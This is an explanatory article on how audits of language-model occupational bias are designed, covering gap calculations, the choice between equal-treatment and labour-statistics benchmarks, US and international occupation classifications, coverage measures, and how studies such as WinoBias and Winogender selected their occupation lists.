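# How many occupations do audits of language-model bias test, and what can be inferred about the rest?

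## What an occupational bias audit measures

An occupational bias audit tests whether a language model's outputs about jobs, workers or applicants differ by a demographic trait such as gender, race or age. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes replies to written requests, called prompts. Employers use these models to sort applications, and designers and fiction writers use them to invent people who hold particular jobs. An applicant rejected by such a system sees only one decision and cannot tell whether a different name would have changed it. An auditor can find out by giving the model the same prompt many times and changing only the trait.

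Audits of language-model bias borrow a method from economists, who for decades have sent employers fictitious applications that differ in the applicant's name and counted who gets a call back. Running such a test on a model costs almost nothing. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) collected 121,600 decisions across 76 occupations from each model they tested, and the final run took about 24 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. Most audits similarly use a great many prompts but a rather short list of occupations.

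Here, an occupation is a category of similar jobs in a classification, such as "stockers and order fillers". A job title is the wording that a prompt or an advertisement uses, such as "shelf stacker" or "order picker", and several titles can belong to one occupation. The two are easy to mix up when counting. The list of 106 in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is partly a list of titles. The official US statistics have a single category for writers and authors, but the paper lists "writer" and "author" separately because the survey of human stereotypes it used had rated them separately.

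### The three common tasks

An association test measures which gender the model attaches to a job. An invented prompt might be "My cousin works as a plumber. Last week", and the auditor checks which pronoun comes next. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and with many models the auditor can read those probabilities directly instead of waiting for it to write. Chen, C R and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, add up the probabilities of all the expressions that indicate a man, those that indicate a woman, and a third group that includes "they", then divide each sum by the total of the three. If "he" gets 0.30, "she" 0.10 and "they" 0.10, with the other half of the probability going to words that carry no gender, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The study used the same 50 sentence templates for all 40 jobs, so that no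 job had its own wording that hinted at a gender.

Audits of generated descriptions ask the model for a longer output, with a prompt such as "Write a short profile of a plumber in Ohio, with a name, an age and a gender." A single profile can't show bias, because every profile has to specify some age and gender, so the auditor repeats the request and counts how often each characteristic appears. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) requested 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of their four models and 1,000 from the fourth. They requested each profile in a new conversation so that the model could not balance it against earlier ones.

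If the prompt does not ask for a gender, researchers have to infer it from the text. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used a second model to do this. When they tested it on narratives whose gender they had fixed in advance, its labels matched the fixed gender 90.5% of the time. They also stated the worker's gender in the prompt and compared how warmly and with how much variety the model wrote about men and women in the same job.

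In the hiring task, the auditor asks the model for a decision, for example: "You are screening applications for a plumbing firm. Should the firm interview Daniel Hartley? Answer yes or no." The prompt includes the application, and the auditor then sends it again with only the name changed, to Claire Hartley. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses this yes-or-no form. Other auditors show the model two candidates at once and ask it to pick one. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) used this form with an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for each of 332,044 Indian job advertisements.

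Results from one task may not hold for another. Association and description tasks test what kind of person the model supplies when the prompt doesn't specify one, whereas a hiring test measures how it treats a particular applicant. For example, a model could describe most chefs as women and still recommend male and female applicants for chef jobs at the same rate.

### The gap for one occupation

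In a hypothetical audit of hiring for bank teller jobs, the auditor writes 200 applications and sends each one twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's.

| Name on the application | Applications | Interviews recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| Woman's | 200 | 112 | 56% |

The gap is the difference in the model's outcome between two demographic groups within one occupation. Here, subtracting the women's rate from the men's gives 62 − 56 = 6 percentage points, so a positive gap favours men and a negative gap favours women. Some auditors instead report a selection-rate ratio, which here is 56/62, or about 0.90.

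Because each application went out twice, we can also calculate the gap from the pairs. Say the model recommended both versions of 105 applications and neither version of 69. In 19 pairs it recommended only the man, and in 7 only the woman. The 174 pairs with matching answers cancel out, so the gap is (19 − 7)/200, again 6 points. Real audits use the same calculation on a larger scale. When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, it said "yes" to only the applicant with a distinctively White name in 953 pairs and to only the applicant with a distinctively Black name in 443. Over 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names.

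With only 26 informative pairs, the teller data fit a true gap of about 1 to about 11 points by the usual calculation. Another thousand teller applications would narrow that range but would not establish the gap for accountants.

In the other two tasks, the outcome is each group's share of the outputs. If 70 of 100 generated tellers are women and 30 are men, the gap is −40 points.

### Two yardsticks

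Whether a gap counts as bias depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the standard is equal treatment, the gap should be zero. If it is agreement with labour statistics, the share of women in the outputs should match the share of women among people who do the job.

Comparing a model's output with an even split between men and women can give a different result from comparing it with labour statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put women at 3.1% of carpenters in 2025. If a model describes 1,000 carpenters and 31 are women, its output matches the statistics exactly but has a gap of almost 94 points between the shares of men and women. If 500 are women, there is no gap, but the share of women is about 47 points above the statistics. For hand packers and packagers, 53.5% of whom are women, an even split is also close to the statistics. An output can also match neither. Among the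 chefs in the model outputs that van der Linden and colleagues collected, the share of women ran from 59% in one model to 100% in another, against 23% in the labour statistics they used.

The benchmark for hiring tests is fairly easy to choose. The two applications are identical, so the make-up of the existing workforce gives no reason to prefer either, and a tool that reproduced the 3.1% would be turning women away. Gao and colleagues therefore treat a gap in either direction as a failure. Bone and colleagues explicitly state that their measure assumes equality between the groups is desirable.

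Descriptions are harder to judge. A novelist who wants a realistic building site and a teacher who wants girls to picture themselves working on one could reasonably want the carpenter described differently. Van der Linden and colleagues compare their profiles with labour statistics but do not treat the statistics as a standard of fairness, because past inequality has shaped the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues likewise call the statistics a reference point and not a target.

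Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fact-or-Fair* that the conflict between accuracy and evenness is partly arithmetical. They scored answers to questions such as which group has the highest rate of something, once for accuracy and once for how evenly the answers were spread across the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With two groups, a model that is right nine times in ten can score at most 0.47 for evenness, and one that is always right scores 0. They propose requiring accuracy when a question is about a statistic and evenness when it calls for a judgement about an individual. That seems sensible, although a request for "a carpenter" doesn't clearly fit either category.

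The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no percentages for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers, such as glaziers and cabinetmakers. An audit that compares a model with those percentages therefore can't assess these occupations, but an audit that tests for equal treatment can, because it needs no outside data.

### From the test to other prompts, models and occupations

People read an audit because they expect its result to hold beyond the exact prompts the auditor used. They may extend the result to other prompts, models or occupations, and each extension needs different evidence.

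A prompt's wording and format can create a disparity. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine models compare résumés that carried cues to ethnic background. When the instructions forbade ties, the selection-rate ratio against the Anglo comparison group was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal and the disparity disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever candidate came first. Similarly, Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that changing a prompt's framing, for instance by mentioning gender, altered the pronoun that older open models preferred in roughly half of cases. Their prompts described people by features such as long hair or a moustache, so the effect may differ in size for jobs.

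Models differ at least as much. Across the fourteen that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap ranged from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Among the 2024 models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined, 1.4% of one model's recommendations went to the woman, compared with 87.3% of another's. Each result applies to a specific version of a model, and providers withdraw versions. Some of the versions used in the 41-occupation study of generated profiles are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the study on them with a second prompt.

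Audit outcomes vary with occupation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that women's callback rates were lower in male-dominated occupations and higher in those associated with women. In the narratives that Gadhia and colleagues generated without stating a gender, the odds that the worker was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. The worker's education and the model's stage of training had much smaller effects.

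Occupations are easier to sample systematically than prompts or models. Nobody can list every possible prompt, and new models keep arriving, but occupations come in official lists of fixed length (the US Standard Occupational Classification has 867). An auditor can sample from such a list and count the occupations left out. Any gap the audit finds still depends on the wording of the prompt and the model tested. If a forced choice produces a false disparity for accountants, it may well produce one for roofers, and testing more occupations will then only repeat the error.

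### Five office jobs and a warehouse

In a hypothetical example, a company audits the screening tool it sells on five office jobs. The gaps are +1 point for payroll clerks, −1 for accountants, 0 for human resources specialists, −2 for administrative assistants and +2 for market analysts. They average zero, and the company advertises the tool as having no gender bias. A hospital group buys it and uses it first for office posts, then for warehouse and nursing posts.

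Suppose the true gap is +9 points for warehouse workers and −8 for nurses. If 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied for each job, the tool would recommend 90 fewer women than men for warehouse work and 80 fewer men than women for nursing. The hospital could not have seen either gap in the five office results. Averaging over all seven jobs would not have helped much either, because the mean is still only about 0.1 points.

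Both gaps may also be close to zero, in which case the hospital has nothing to worry about. How much can be inferred from the office results depends on the between-occupation spread, which is how much the true gap varies from one occupation to another. If the spread is small, results for five jobs are informative about the other two. There is some reason to doubt that it is small here. Callback rates followed the gender make-up of occupations in at least one large audit, and women are 24.6% of hand freight and stock movers but 8.1% of industrial truck operators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

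Published research can have the same limit as the invented company. Bone and colleagues state explicitly that they tested only occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, because the online labour data they used to build their applications lean heavily towards white-collar work. A reader who remembers only that ten models showed bias in hiring may still apply the finding to warehouse jobs.

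An audit's target population is all the occupations its conclusion is meant to apply to. Its tested set is the occupations it tests. Coverage is the share of the target population that is in the tested set. The seller of a tool usually picks the tested set, but the buyer determines the target population, often later and without telling the seller.

An unqualified claim of "no gender bias in hiring" applies to every occupation, and the audit tested five of 867, or 0.6%. It tested five of the seven occupations the hospital cares about, or 71%. But if the hospital receives 10,000 applications a month and 9,000 are for the two untested occupations, warehouse work and nursing, the audit covers only 10% of the tool's uses.

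## Defining the population of occupations and measuring coverage

The coverage figures of 0.6%, 71% and 10% in the hospital example describe the same audit of five office jobs, but each is a share of a different total. For US audits, the total usually comes from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the list that federal agencies must use when they publish statistics on occupations.

### The US classification, level by level

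The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) covers all work for pay or profit, including military jobs. Its 2018 version has four levels. The job counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers for May 2025.

| Level | Categories in the SOC | Example | Code | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | Life, physical, and social science occupations | 19-0000 | 1,473,260 |
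| Minor group | 98 | Life scientists | 19-1000 | 386,900 |
| Broad occupation | 459 | Agricultural and food scientists | 19-1010 | 31,890 |
| Detailed occupation | 867 | Animal scientists | 19-1011 | 3,100 |

The first two digits of a code give the major group, the third the minor group, the fourth and fifth the broad occupation, and the last the detailed occupation. Animal scientists, food scientists (19-1012), and soil and plant scientists (19-1013) belong to the same broad occupation, so their codes differ only in the last digit.

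A title such as "coronary care unit staff nurse" goes under registered nurses. Workers who fit no specific category go into a leftover category, such as "engineers, all other", which has 154,070 jobs. Employers don't advertise for an "engineer, all other", so an auditor who wanted to test all 867 occupations would have to choose a real job title to represent each leftover category.

The total also changes over time. The first SOC, in 1977, had 662 detailed occupations. The next version is due in 2028, and the government expects to publish its final structure in 2027, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*.

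A revision of the SOC can move an occupation from one group to another. The SOC currently classifies 911 call-takers under office and administrative support, and the National 911 Program's *Telecommunicator Job Reclassification*, last updated in June 2026, describes a continuing effort to move them to protective services. If that effort succeeds, an audit that includes call-takers will cover a different major group without any change to the test. Auditors should therefore report which version of the SOC they use.

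### Other lists to count against

The employer survey has about 830 occupations instead of the SOC's 867 because it omits the military group and combines some other occupations. For instance, it puts home health aides and personal care aides in a single row, while the SOC lists them as two detailed occupations.

The survey counted 155,495,730 jobs. It does not cover the self-employed, private households or most of agriculture. For example, it counted only 6,500 jobs for farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers, because most farmers work for themselves. An auditor who weights occupations by these figures will give farmers almost no weight.

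The Current Population Survey interviews households, so it includes the self-employed and farm workers. Many audits use its gender and race percentages as a benchmark. For 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated total employment at 163.5 million people, including 2.2 million in agriculture. The survey sorts workers into roughly 570 occupations.

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes each occupation's tasks, skills and tools, which helps an auditor write realistic applications. It divides some SOC occupations into narrower ones. Its 2019 list has 1,016 titles, with detailed data for 923.

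Many countries outside the United States use or adapt the International Labour Organization's ISCO-08, which has 436 categories at its most detailed level. The United Kingdom has its own classification, SOC 2020, with 412.

Large employers may have their own lists of occupations. The US federal government sorts its civilian posts into more than 600 job series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026). For a screening tool that only federal agencies use, that list is a better basis for measuring coverage than the SOC.

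The choice of list strongly affects the coverage figure. The table assumes an audit of 40 occupations, each matching exactly one category in every list.

| List | Categories | Coverage by 40 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET, occupations with detailed data | 923 | 4.3% |
| US SOC, 2018 | 867 | 4.6% |
| US employer survey, May 2025 | about 830 | 4.8% |
| US federal job series | over 600 | under 6.7% |
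| Current Population Survey | about 570 | 7.0% |
| ISCO-08 | 436 | 9.2% |
| UK SOC 2020 | 412 | 9.7% |

The same set of tested occupations covers twice as large a share of the British list as of the American one. Coverage percentages from different countries are therefore hard to compare unless auditors map both national lists to a common one, such as ISCO-08.

### Four ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of occupations tested. An audit of 15 occupations covers 1.7% of the 867 in the SOC, and the study of generated profiles, which tests 41, covers 4.7%. This measure gives animal scientists the same weight as registered nurses, who hold about 1,100 times as many jobs. Equal weighting is reasonable if the audit's claim is about every occupation, for example that a tool shows no large gap in any of them.

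Coverage by employment is instead the share of all jobs that are in the tested occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025*, the three largest are home health and personal care aides (4.3 million), retail salespersons (3.9 million) and fast food and counter workers (3.9 million). Together they account for 12.1 million of the 155.5 million jobs, or about 8%. An audit of just these three would cover about 0.3% of occupations by number, but a larger share of jobs than many much longer lists.

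An audit can also cover a larger share of occupations than of jobs. Ten of the engineering occupations in the employer survey, including nuclear, petroleum and agricultural engineers, have fewer than 50,000 jobs each. An audit of all ten would cover 1.2% of occupations but 0.1% of jobs.

An auditor can also count the major groups that include at least one tested occupation. This shows which whole areas of work the audit left out. It is also the easiest measure to score well on, because testing one occupation from each group gives 100% coverage with only 23 occupations, or 2.7% of all occupations. Occupations within a major group can differ widely. Healthcare practitioners and technical occupations include dietetic technicians, who earn $40,630 a year on average, and pediatric surgeons, who earn $502,050. A result for registered nurses, who are in the same group, may not apply to either.

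For the buyer of a hiring tool, the most relevant measure is usually coverage by use, which is the share of applications or requests the tool handles that concern tested occupations. Normally only the organisation that runs the tool has the figures, so the seller can publish the list of tested occupations and let each buyer calculate its own coverage.

### Forty job titles from WinoBias

In 2018 Zhao and colleagues published WinoBias, which gives a program sentences that mention two workers and tests whether it links "he" or "she" to the one who fits the gender stereotype. Other researchers have since reused its 40 job titles. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) used them to test models that answer questions about pictures, and described them as "40 representative occupations".

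Here is the list, sorted by how well each title matches the SOC. A few of the matches are debatable.

| Match with the SOC | Titles |
|---|---|
| One detailed occupation | accountant, auditor, baker, carpenter, cashier, CEO, editor, farmer, hairdresser, housekeeper, janitor, lawyer, librarian, receptionist, sheriff, writer |
| Several possible occupations, or unclear | analyst, assistant, attendant, chief, cleaner, clerk, construction worker, cook, counselor, designer, developer, driver, guard, laborer, manager, mechanic, mover, nurse, physician, salesperson, secretary, sewer, supervisor, teacher |

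If every title counts as one occupation, the list covers 4.6% of the SOC. If only the clear matches count, it covers 1.7%. Those matches are 16 titles but 15 occupations, because accountants and auditors share a code.

The titles do better by major group. Even a vague title often belongs clearly to one group: "cook" could mean a fast food cook or a restaurant cook, but both are in food preparation. On this basis the list includes 18 of the 23 groups, or 78%. The five it misses are:

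- architecture and engineering
- life, physical, and social science
- healthcare support
- farming, fishing, and forestry
- military specific occupations

The list includes "farmer" but still misses the farming group, because the SOC classifies farmers under management and uses the farming group mostly for the people they hire. Healthcare support is a more serious omission because it includes home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation in the employer survey. A list can therefore include most of the major groups and still leave out an occupation with 4.3 million jobs.

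Coverage by use depends on who is using the model. A supermarket chain might receive 20,000 applications a month, of which 8,000 are for cashiers, 2,000 for bakers and 10,000 for shelf stockers. The WinoBias titles include cashier and baker, so they cover half of the applications. A chain of dental clinics might receive 1,000 applications, of which 250 are for receptionists, 400 for dental assistants and 350 for dental hygienists. WinoBias includes receptionist, so coverage is 25%, or 65% if the auditor decides that testing "assistant" also tests dental assistants.

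### Matching job titles to occupations

The same decision affects coverage by employment, because the auditor needs a job count for each title. The table gives job counts, in millions, for ten WinoBias titles matched in two ways. The narrow match uses the nearest detailed occupation, and the wide match uses a larger category where the title could plausibly refer to one.

| Title | Narrow match | Jobs | Wide match | Jobs |
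|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | General and operations managers | 3.5 | All management occupations | 11.1 |
| Teacher | Elementary school teachers | 1.4 | All education and library occupations | 9.1 |
| Carpenter, construction worker | Carpenters, construction laborers | 1.8 | All construction and extraction occupations | 6.4 |
| Nurse | Registered nurses | 3.4 | Registered, practical and vocational nurses | 4.0 |
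| Developer | Software developers | 1.7 | All software and web developers, programmers and testers | 2.2 |
| Salesperson | Retail salespersons | 3.9 | No change | 3.9 |
| Cashier | Cashiers | 3.1 | No change | 3.1 |
| Accountant, auditor | Accountants and auditors | 1.4 | No change | 1.4 |

The narrow matches add up to about 20 million jobs, or 13% of the total, and the wide ones to about 41 million, or roughly 27%. The other 30 titles would raise both figures, so even with narrow matching the full list covers more than 13% of jobs, compared with at most 4.6% of occupations.

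The wide figure is hard to defend. Its category for "manager" includes managers of funeral homes and casinos, and testing the word "manager" alone doesn't show how a model would treat applicants for those jobs. The narrow figure also has a problem, since a prompt about a "teacher" doesn't specify an elementary school. An auditor could report both numbers as a range or use more specific titles in the prompts.

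Some titles have no good match. "Laborer" could mean a construction laborer, a farm laborer or someone who moves freight by hand, and these jobs are in three different major groups.

"Supervisor" is harder to match to a code, because the SOC spreads supervisors across several codes and major groups, with different rules for different kinds of work. In groups such as construction, production and office support, people who spend at least 80% of their time supervising have their own categories, such as "first-line supervisors of construction trades and extraction workers", with 812,210 jobs. People who supervise accountants or engineers generally count as accountants or engineers, because the SOC treats their work as similar to their staff's. If their main work is planning and directing resources, they count as managers.

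The major group for life, physical, and social science is a poor match for the word "scientist." It includes foresters, whom few people would call scientists, and excludes the 262,440 data scientists, who are in the computer and mathematical group. Using this match would let an auditor claim to cover 1.47 million jobs by testing one word. The group's gender percentage would also be a poor benchmark for foresters or data scientists.

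Testing both "accountant" and "auditor" can be worthwhile because people may associate the two words with different kinds of worker. But the two titles share one occupation code and one job count, so counting the 1.45 million jobs once for each title will overstate coverage by almost a percentage point.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the Direct Match Title File, which lists job titles that belong to exactly one detailed occupation. An auditor can look up each planned title and replace any that aren't listed with more specific ones. Checking forty titles takes an afternoon, whereas studies of thousands of job advertisements need software to do the matching.

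If an audit is about how a model responds to everyday language, a general title such as "supervisor" may be better to test than a more specific one, since it is what people type. The auditor can then report both the number of titles tested and the number of distinct occupations they match. For WinoBias, that would be 40 titles and 15 clear matches.

### Occupations without published demographic data

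Occupations below the 50,000-worker cutoff, such as glaziers, lack published percentages mainly because of how the government collects the data. Employers can describe their jobs in detail, and the people who assign occupation codes can often ask them follow-up questions. But data on workers' gender, age and race come mostly from household surveys, which collect a person's occupation and a very brief description of their main duties, and usually nobody can call back to clarify. If two occupations differ only in a small detail, the answers may not be enough to tell them apart.

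Sample size is the other difficulty. A household survey that reached one worker in 3,000 would find about 17 people in an occupation with 50,000 workers. If half of those workers were women, the survey's estimate could easily be anywhere from 26% to 74%. The survey would find only about one of the 3,100 animal scientists, so it would estimate that either 0% or 100% of them are women. Combining several months of interviews helps, but the Current Population Survey returns to the same households, so a year's data contain far fewer than twelve times as many different people as one month's.

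The employer survey lists 18 detailed engineering occupations. Ten of them have fewer than 50,000 jobs each and 176,260 in total. An audit limited to the other eight would leave out more than half of the engineering occupations but only about 10% of the engineers, so the loss is easy to overlook when coverage is measured by employment. The exact number of missing occupations may differ, because the cutoff for publishing percentages uses the household survey's own estimates.

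An occupation can be tested for equal treatment even when the percentage of women in it is unknown. In *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024) used WinoBias sentences to test language models both for equal treatment and for how closely their choices matched the statistics. For each occupation, they took how often the model chose it when the sentence referred to a woman and subtracted how often the model chose it when the sentence referred to a man. The average absolute difference measures equal treatment. They then plotted the differences against the share of women in each occupation and took the slope of the line. A slope of 2 would mean that the model's choices followed the statistics exactly.

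A model can rank very differently on the two scores. Of the models tested, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, had the slope closest to the statistics, at 2.1, but the worst balance score, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Using a larger category may not fill the gap. Animal scientists, who study farm animals, belong to a broad occupation with only 31,890 jobs, which is still below 50,000. The next level up, life scientists, is large enough, but a figure for all life scientists could be quite wrong for animal scientists.

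Employers' own reports are even less detailed. US companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the gender and race of their staff each year, but only for 10 broad job categories. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in July 2026 to drop this requirement, subject to public comment and final approval, according to Greene (2026) in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

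The best option for small occupations is probably the American Community Survey, a much larger household survey from the Census Bureau. Auditors can combine five years of its data to get usable percentages for occupations that the Current Population Survey is too small to measure. But its occupation categories are no finer, so it still can't separate animal scientists from soil scientists.

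## How audits choose their occupations

All fifteen audits in the table below used purposive selection, which means choosing occupations by judgement or convenience instead of at random. Several reused a list that somebody else had chosen that way years earlier. An auditor could instead pick 40 occupations at random from all 867 in the SOC.

### Ten years of occupation lists

The oldest of these lists comes from research on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a long row of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) combined word pairs such as "she" and "he" into a single gender direction, then measured how strongly each of 327 occupation words leaned along it in an embedding of Google News articles. Scores run from 0, for a word with no gender component,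 to 1, for a word with no other component. The average was 0.08, but it depends on which words are on the list. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) made a similar comparison for 62 British occupations.

Other researchers tested coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, which has 40 job titles. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced a separate test, Winogender, which has 60 one-word titles. Each worker appears in a sentence with another person, such as a paramedic with a passenger. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) used its own list, and *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) used 32 titles.

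*Bias in Bios* (2019) tested programs that guess a person's occupation from an online biography, and compared how often they were right about women and about men in each occupation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) followed gender bias through the training of a language model. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb had models screen résumés for jobs in India.

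| Year | Audit | Task | Number tested | Selection rule | Share of 867 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Word associations | 327 words | Occupation words common in news text | 37.7% |
| 2018 | *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* | Word associations | 62 one-word titles | Reliable UK statistics and a one-word name | 7.2% |
| 2018 | *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* | Coreference, word prediction | 64 titles | Hand-picked | 7.4% |
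| 2018 | Zhao and colleagues (WinoBias) | Coreference | 40 titles | From US labour statistics, half mostly male and half mostly female | 4.6% |
| 2018 | Rudinger and colleagues (Winogender) | Coreference | 60 one-word titles | 57 from an earlier study, 3 added | 6.9% |
| 2019 | *Bias in Bios* | Guessing occupations | 28 titles, some merged | Most frequent in a sample of web text | 3.2% |
| 2020 | Brown and colleagues (GPT-3) | Word prediction | 388 titles | No rule stated | 44.8% |
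| 2021 | *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* | Coreference | 32 titles | 16 labelled male, 16 labelled female | 3.7% |
| 2022 | *The Birth of Bias* | Word associations during training | 54 words | Labour statistics from an earlier study | 6.2% |
| 2024 | Ko and colleagues | Coreference, choosing a job | 40 titles | WinoBias list with two replacements | 4.6% |
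| 2025 (first version 2022) | Chen and colleagues (OccuGender) | Word prediction | 40 titles | Among the most male and most female US jobs | 4.6% |
| 2025 | Chen and colleagues | Generated stories | 106 titles | In both US statistics and a 2003 survey of stereotypes | 12.2% |
| 2026 | Bone and colleagues | Hiring decisions | 76 occupations | Usually require a bachelor's degree | 8.8% |
| 2026 | Gadhia and colleagues | Generated narratives | 15 titles | Inherited list, cut by frequency, statistics and a pilot | 1.7% |
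| 2026 | Roy and colleagues | Résumé screening | 14 job descriptions | Public recruitment material from five Indian sectors | 1.6% |

Where the table counts words, titles or job descriptions instead of SOC occupations, the percentage is an upper limit. For example, the hand-picked list from 2018 has 65 entries, but "attorney" appears twice, and "doctor" and "physician" are separate entries.

The two largest lists are also among the loosest in what they count as an occupation. GPT-3's list includes "professor emeritus", which usually means a retired professor. The most male words on the 2016 list include "protege", "warrior" and "boss", and the most female include "socialite". Neither list usefully covers anywhere near 40% of the SOC.

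### Reusing an earlier list

Audits that copy an earlier list of occupations also copy its mistakes. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted "warrior" as an occupation in 2016, and the list in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) still included it, along with "student", "valedictorian" and "protagonist". Averages over such a list therefore include characters in stories as well as real occupations.

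Winogender took 57 of its 60 occupation titles from a 2017 study of gender associations by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. *The Birth of Bias* took its labour statistics from the same study. SoWinoBias shares 20 of its 32 titles with WinoBias. The other 12 include "leader", "president" and "boss", which are ranks more than occupations.

Reusing a list of occupations can make the evidence look broader than it is. If ten studies test ten models on the 40 WinoBias titles, together they still cover at most 4.6% of occupations. Their agreement is good evidence about those titles, but it adds no evidence about occupations outside the list, such as forklift driver.

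An audit that reuses a list of occupations also inherits the weight given to each one. WinoBias uses every title equally often, so a sheriff counts as much as a salesperson in an average score. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes nurses, salespeople and managers much rarer in the test than in real life.

### Taking the most male and most female jobs

For OccuGender, Chen and colleagues picked 20 jobs from among those with the highest share of women, 20 from among those with the highest share of men, and none from in between. Women made up an average of 89.2% of workers in the first group and 5.6% in the second.

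Testing only jobs held mostly by women or mostly by men exaggerates how much bias varies between occupations. If the share of women were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across all occupations, its standard deviation would be about 29 points. In a set with half its jobs near 89.2% women and half near 5.6%, it is about 42 points. If a model's gap rises in a straight line with the share of women, the variation between occupations due to this trend will look about 1.45 times as large as it is.

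Correlations grow too. In the same example, if the correlation between the gap and the share of women is 0.50 across all occupations, it will be about 0.64 in the tested set. The model looks more closely tied to the stereotype only because of the choice of occupations.

An audit that tests only strongly stereotyped occupations can also miss what happens in mixed ones. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that language models, mostly from 2024, often gave neutral or slightly male jobs such as lawyer to women in the stories they generated. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 of the 106 occupations, and men were for only 5. An audit of just carpenters and secretaries would probably have found the usual stereotypes and missed much of this shift towards women.

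WinoBias has a better spread, from carpenters (2% women) to secretaries (95%), and six of its titles are within ten points of an even split. However, its scoring treats every title as either a male or a female stereotype. Salespeople, at 48% women, count as male and editors, at 52%, as female, although the two jobs differ by only four points.

### Requiring a title to be common in text

Researchers often keep only the job titles that appear in text often enough to measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent words in their embedding, and *Bias in Bios* used the occupations that appeared most often in a sample of web pages.

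A related rule keeps only one-word titles, because older methods handled single words more easily. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* dropped five of its 64 titles from the word-prediction test for this reason: air traffic controller, dental hygienist, flight attendant, physician's assistant and police officer. The same rule would exclude home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation in the US employer survey.

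How often people write about a job is a poor guide to how many people do it. News articles mention plenty of singers and politicians, so the 2016 list includes "crooner" and "parliamentarian". An audit of common words therefore leans towards jobs that people often write about.

Bias may also differ for rare job titles. Rudinger and colleagues warned that when an occupation seldom appeared in the training data, the statistical systems of the time could rely heavily on its few pairings with "he" or "she" and become overconfident. Today's language models learn differently and may not have this problem, but an audit that removes rare titles can't show whether they do.

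### Requiring published demographic data

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* kept only occupations with reliable official employment figures. In the US, the same rule would exclude most occupations below the 50,000-worker cutoff.

Requiring a second source narrows the list further. For their study of stories, Chen and colleagues also needed ratings of how strongly people associate each job with men or women. They took these from a 2003 survey that used a scale from 1 to 7. Few people had heard of data scientists in 2003, so that title was unlikely to be on the list.

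This rule selects larger and longer-established occupations. It is still unknown whether models treat people differently in small or new ones, and audits that follow the rule can't show this. Hiring audits that test for equal treatment don't need the rule.

### Merging specific titles into familiar ones

Common job titles often cover several official categories, so researchers who want a benchmark for a title have to combine them. Ko and colleagues matched "supervisor" to 16 categories, from police supervisors to landscaping supervisors, and calculated that 39% of supervisors were women. That average doesn't show how much the categories differ, since two equally large jobs with 10% and 68% women would also average 39%. A model could favour men as construction supervisors and women as office supervisors, and a prompt that used only the word "supervisor" would not reveal either bias.

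The match for "assistant" covers 15 categories, including teaching assistants, dental assistants and four kinds of secretary. The match for "secretary" consists of those same four, so the two titles' benchmarks overlap. The match for "mechanic" includes mechanical engineers, who are in a different major group from mechanics.

How an audit defines an occupation can reverse its finding. WinoBias gives the share of women among cleaners as 89%. Ko and colleagues pooled maids with janitors and got 58%. A model that describes 75% of cleaners as women would understate their share by 14 points against the first figure and overstate it by 17 points against the second.

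*Bias in Bios* merged titles such as "economics professor" into "professor". This puts more biographies in each category, but a gap found for professors in general may not apply to professors of nursing or engineering.

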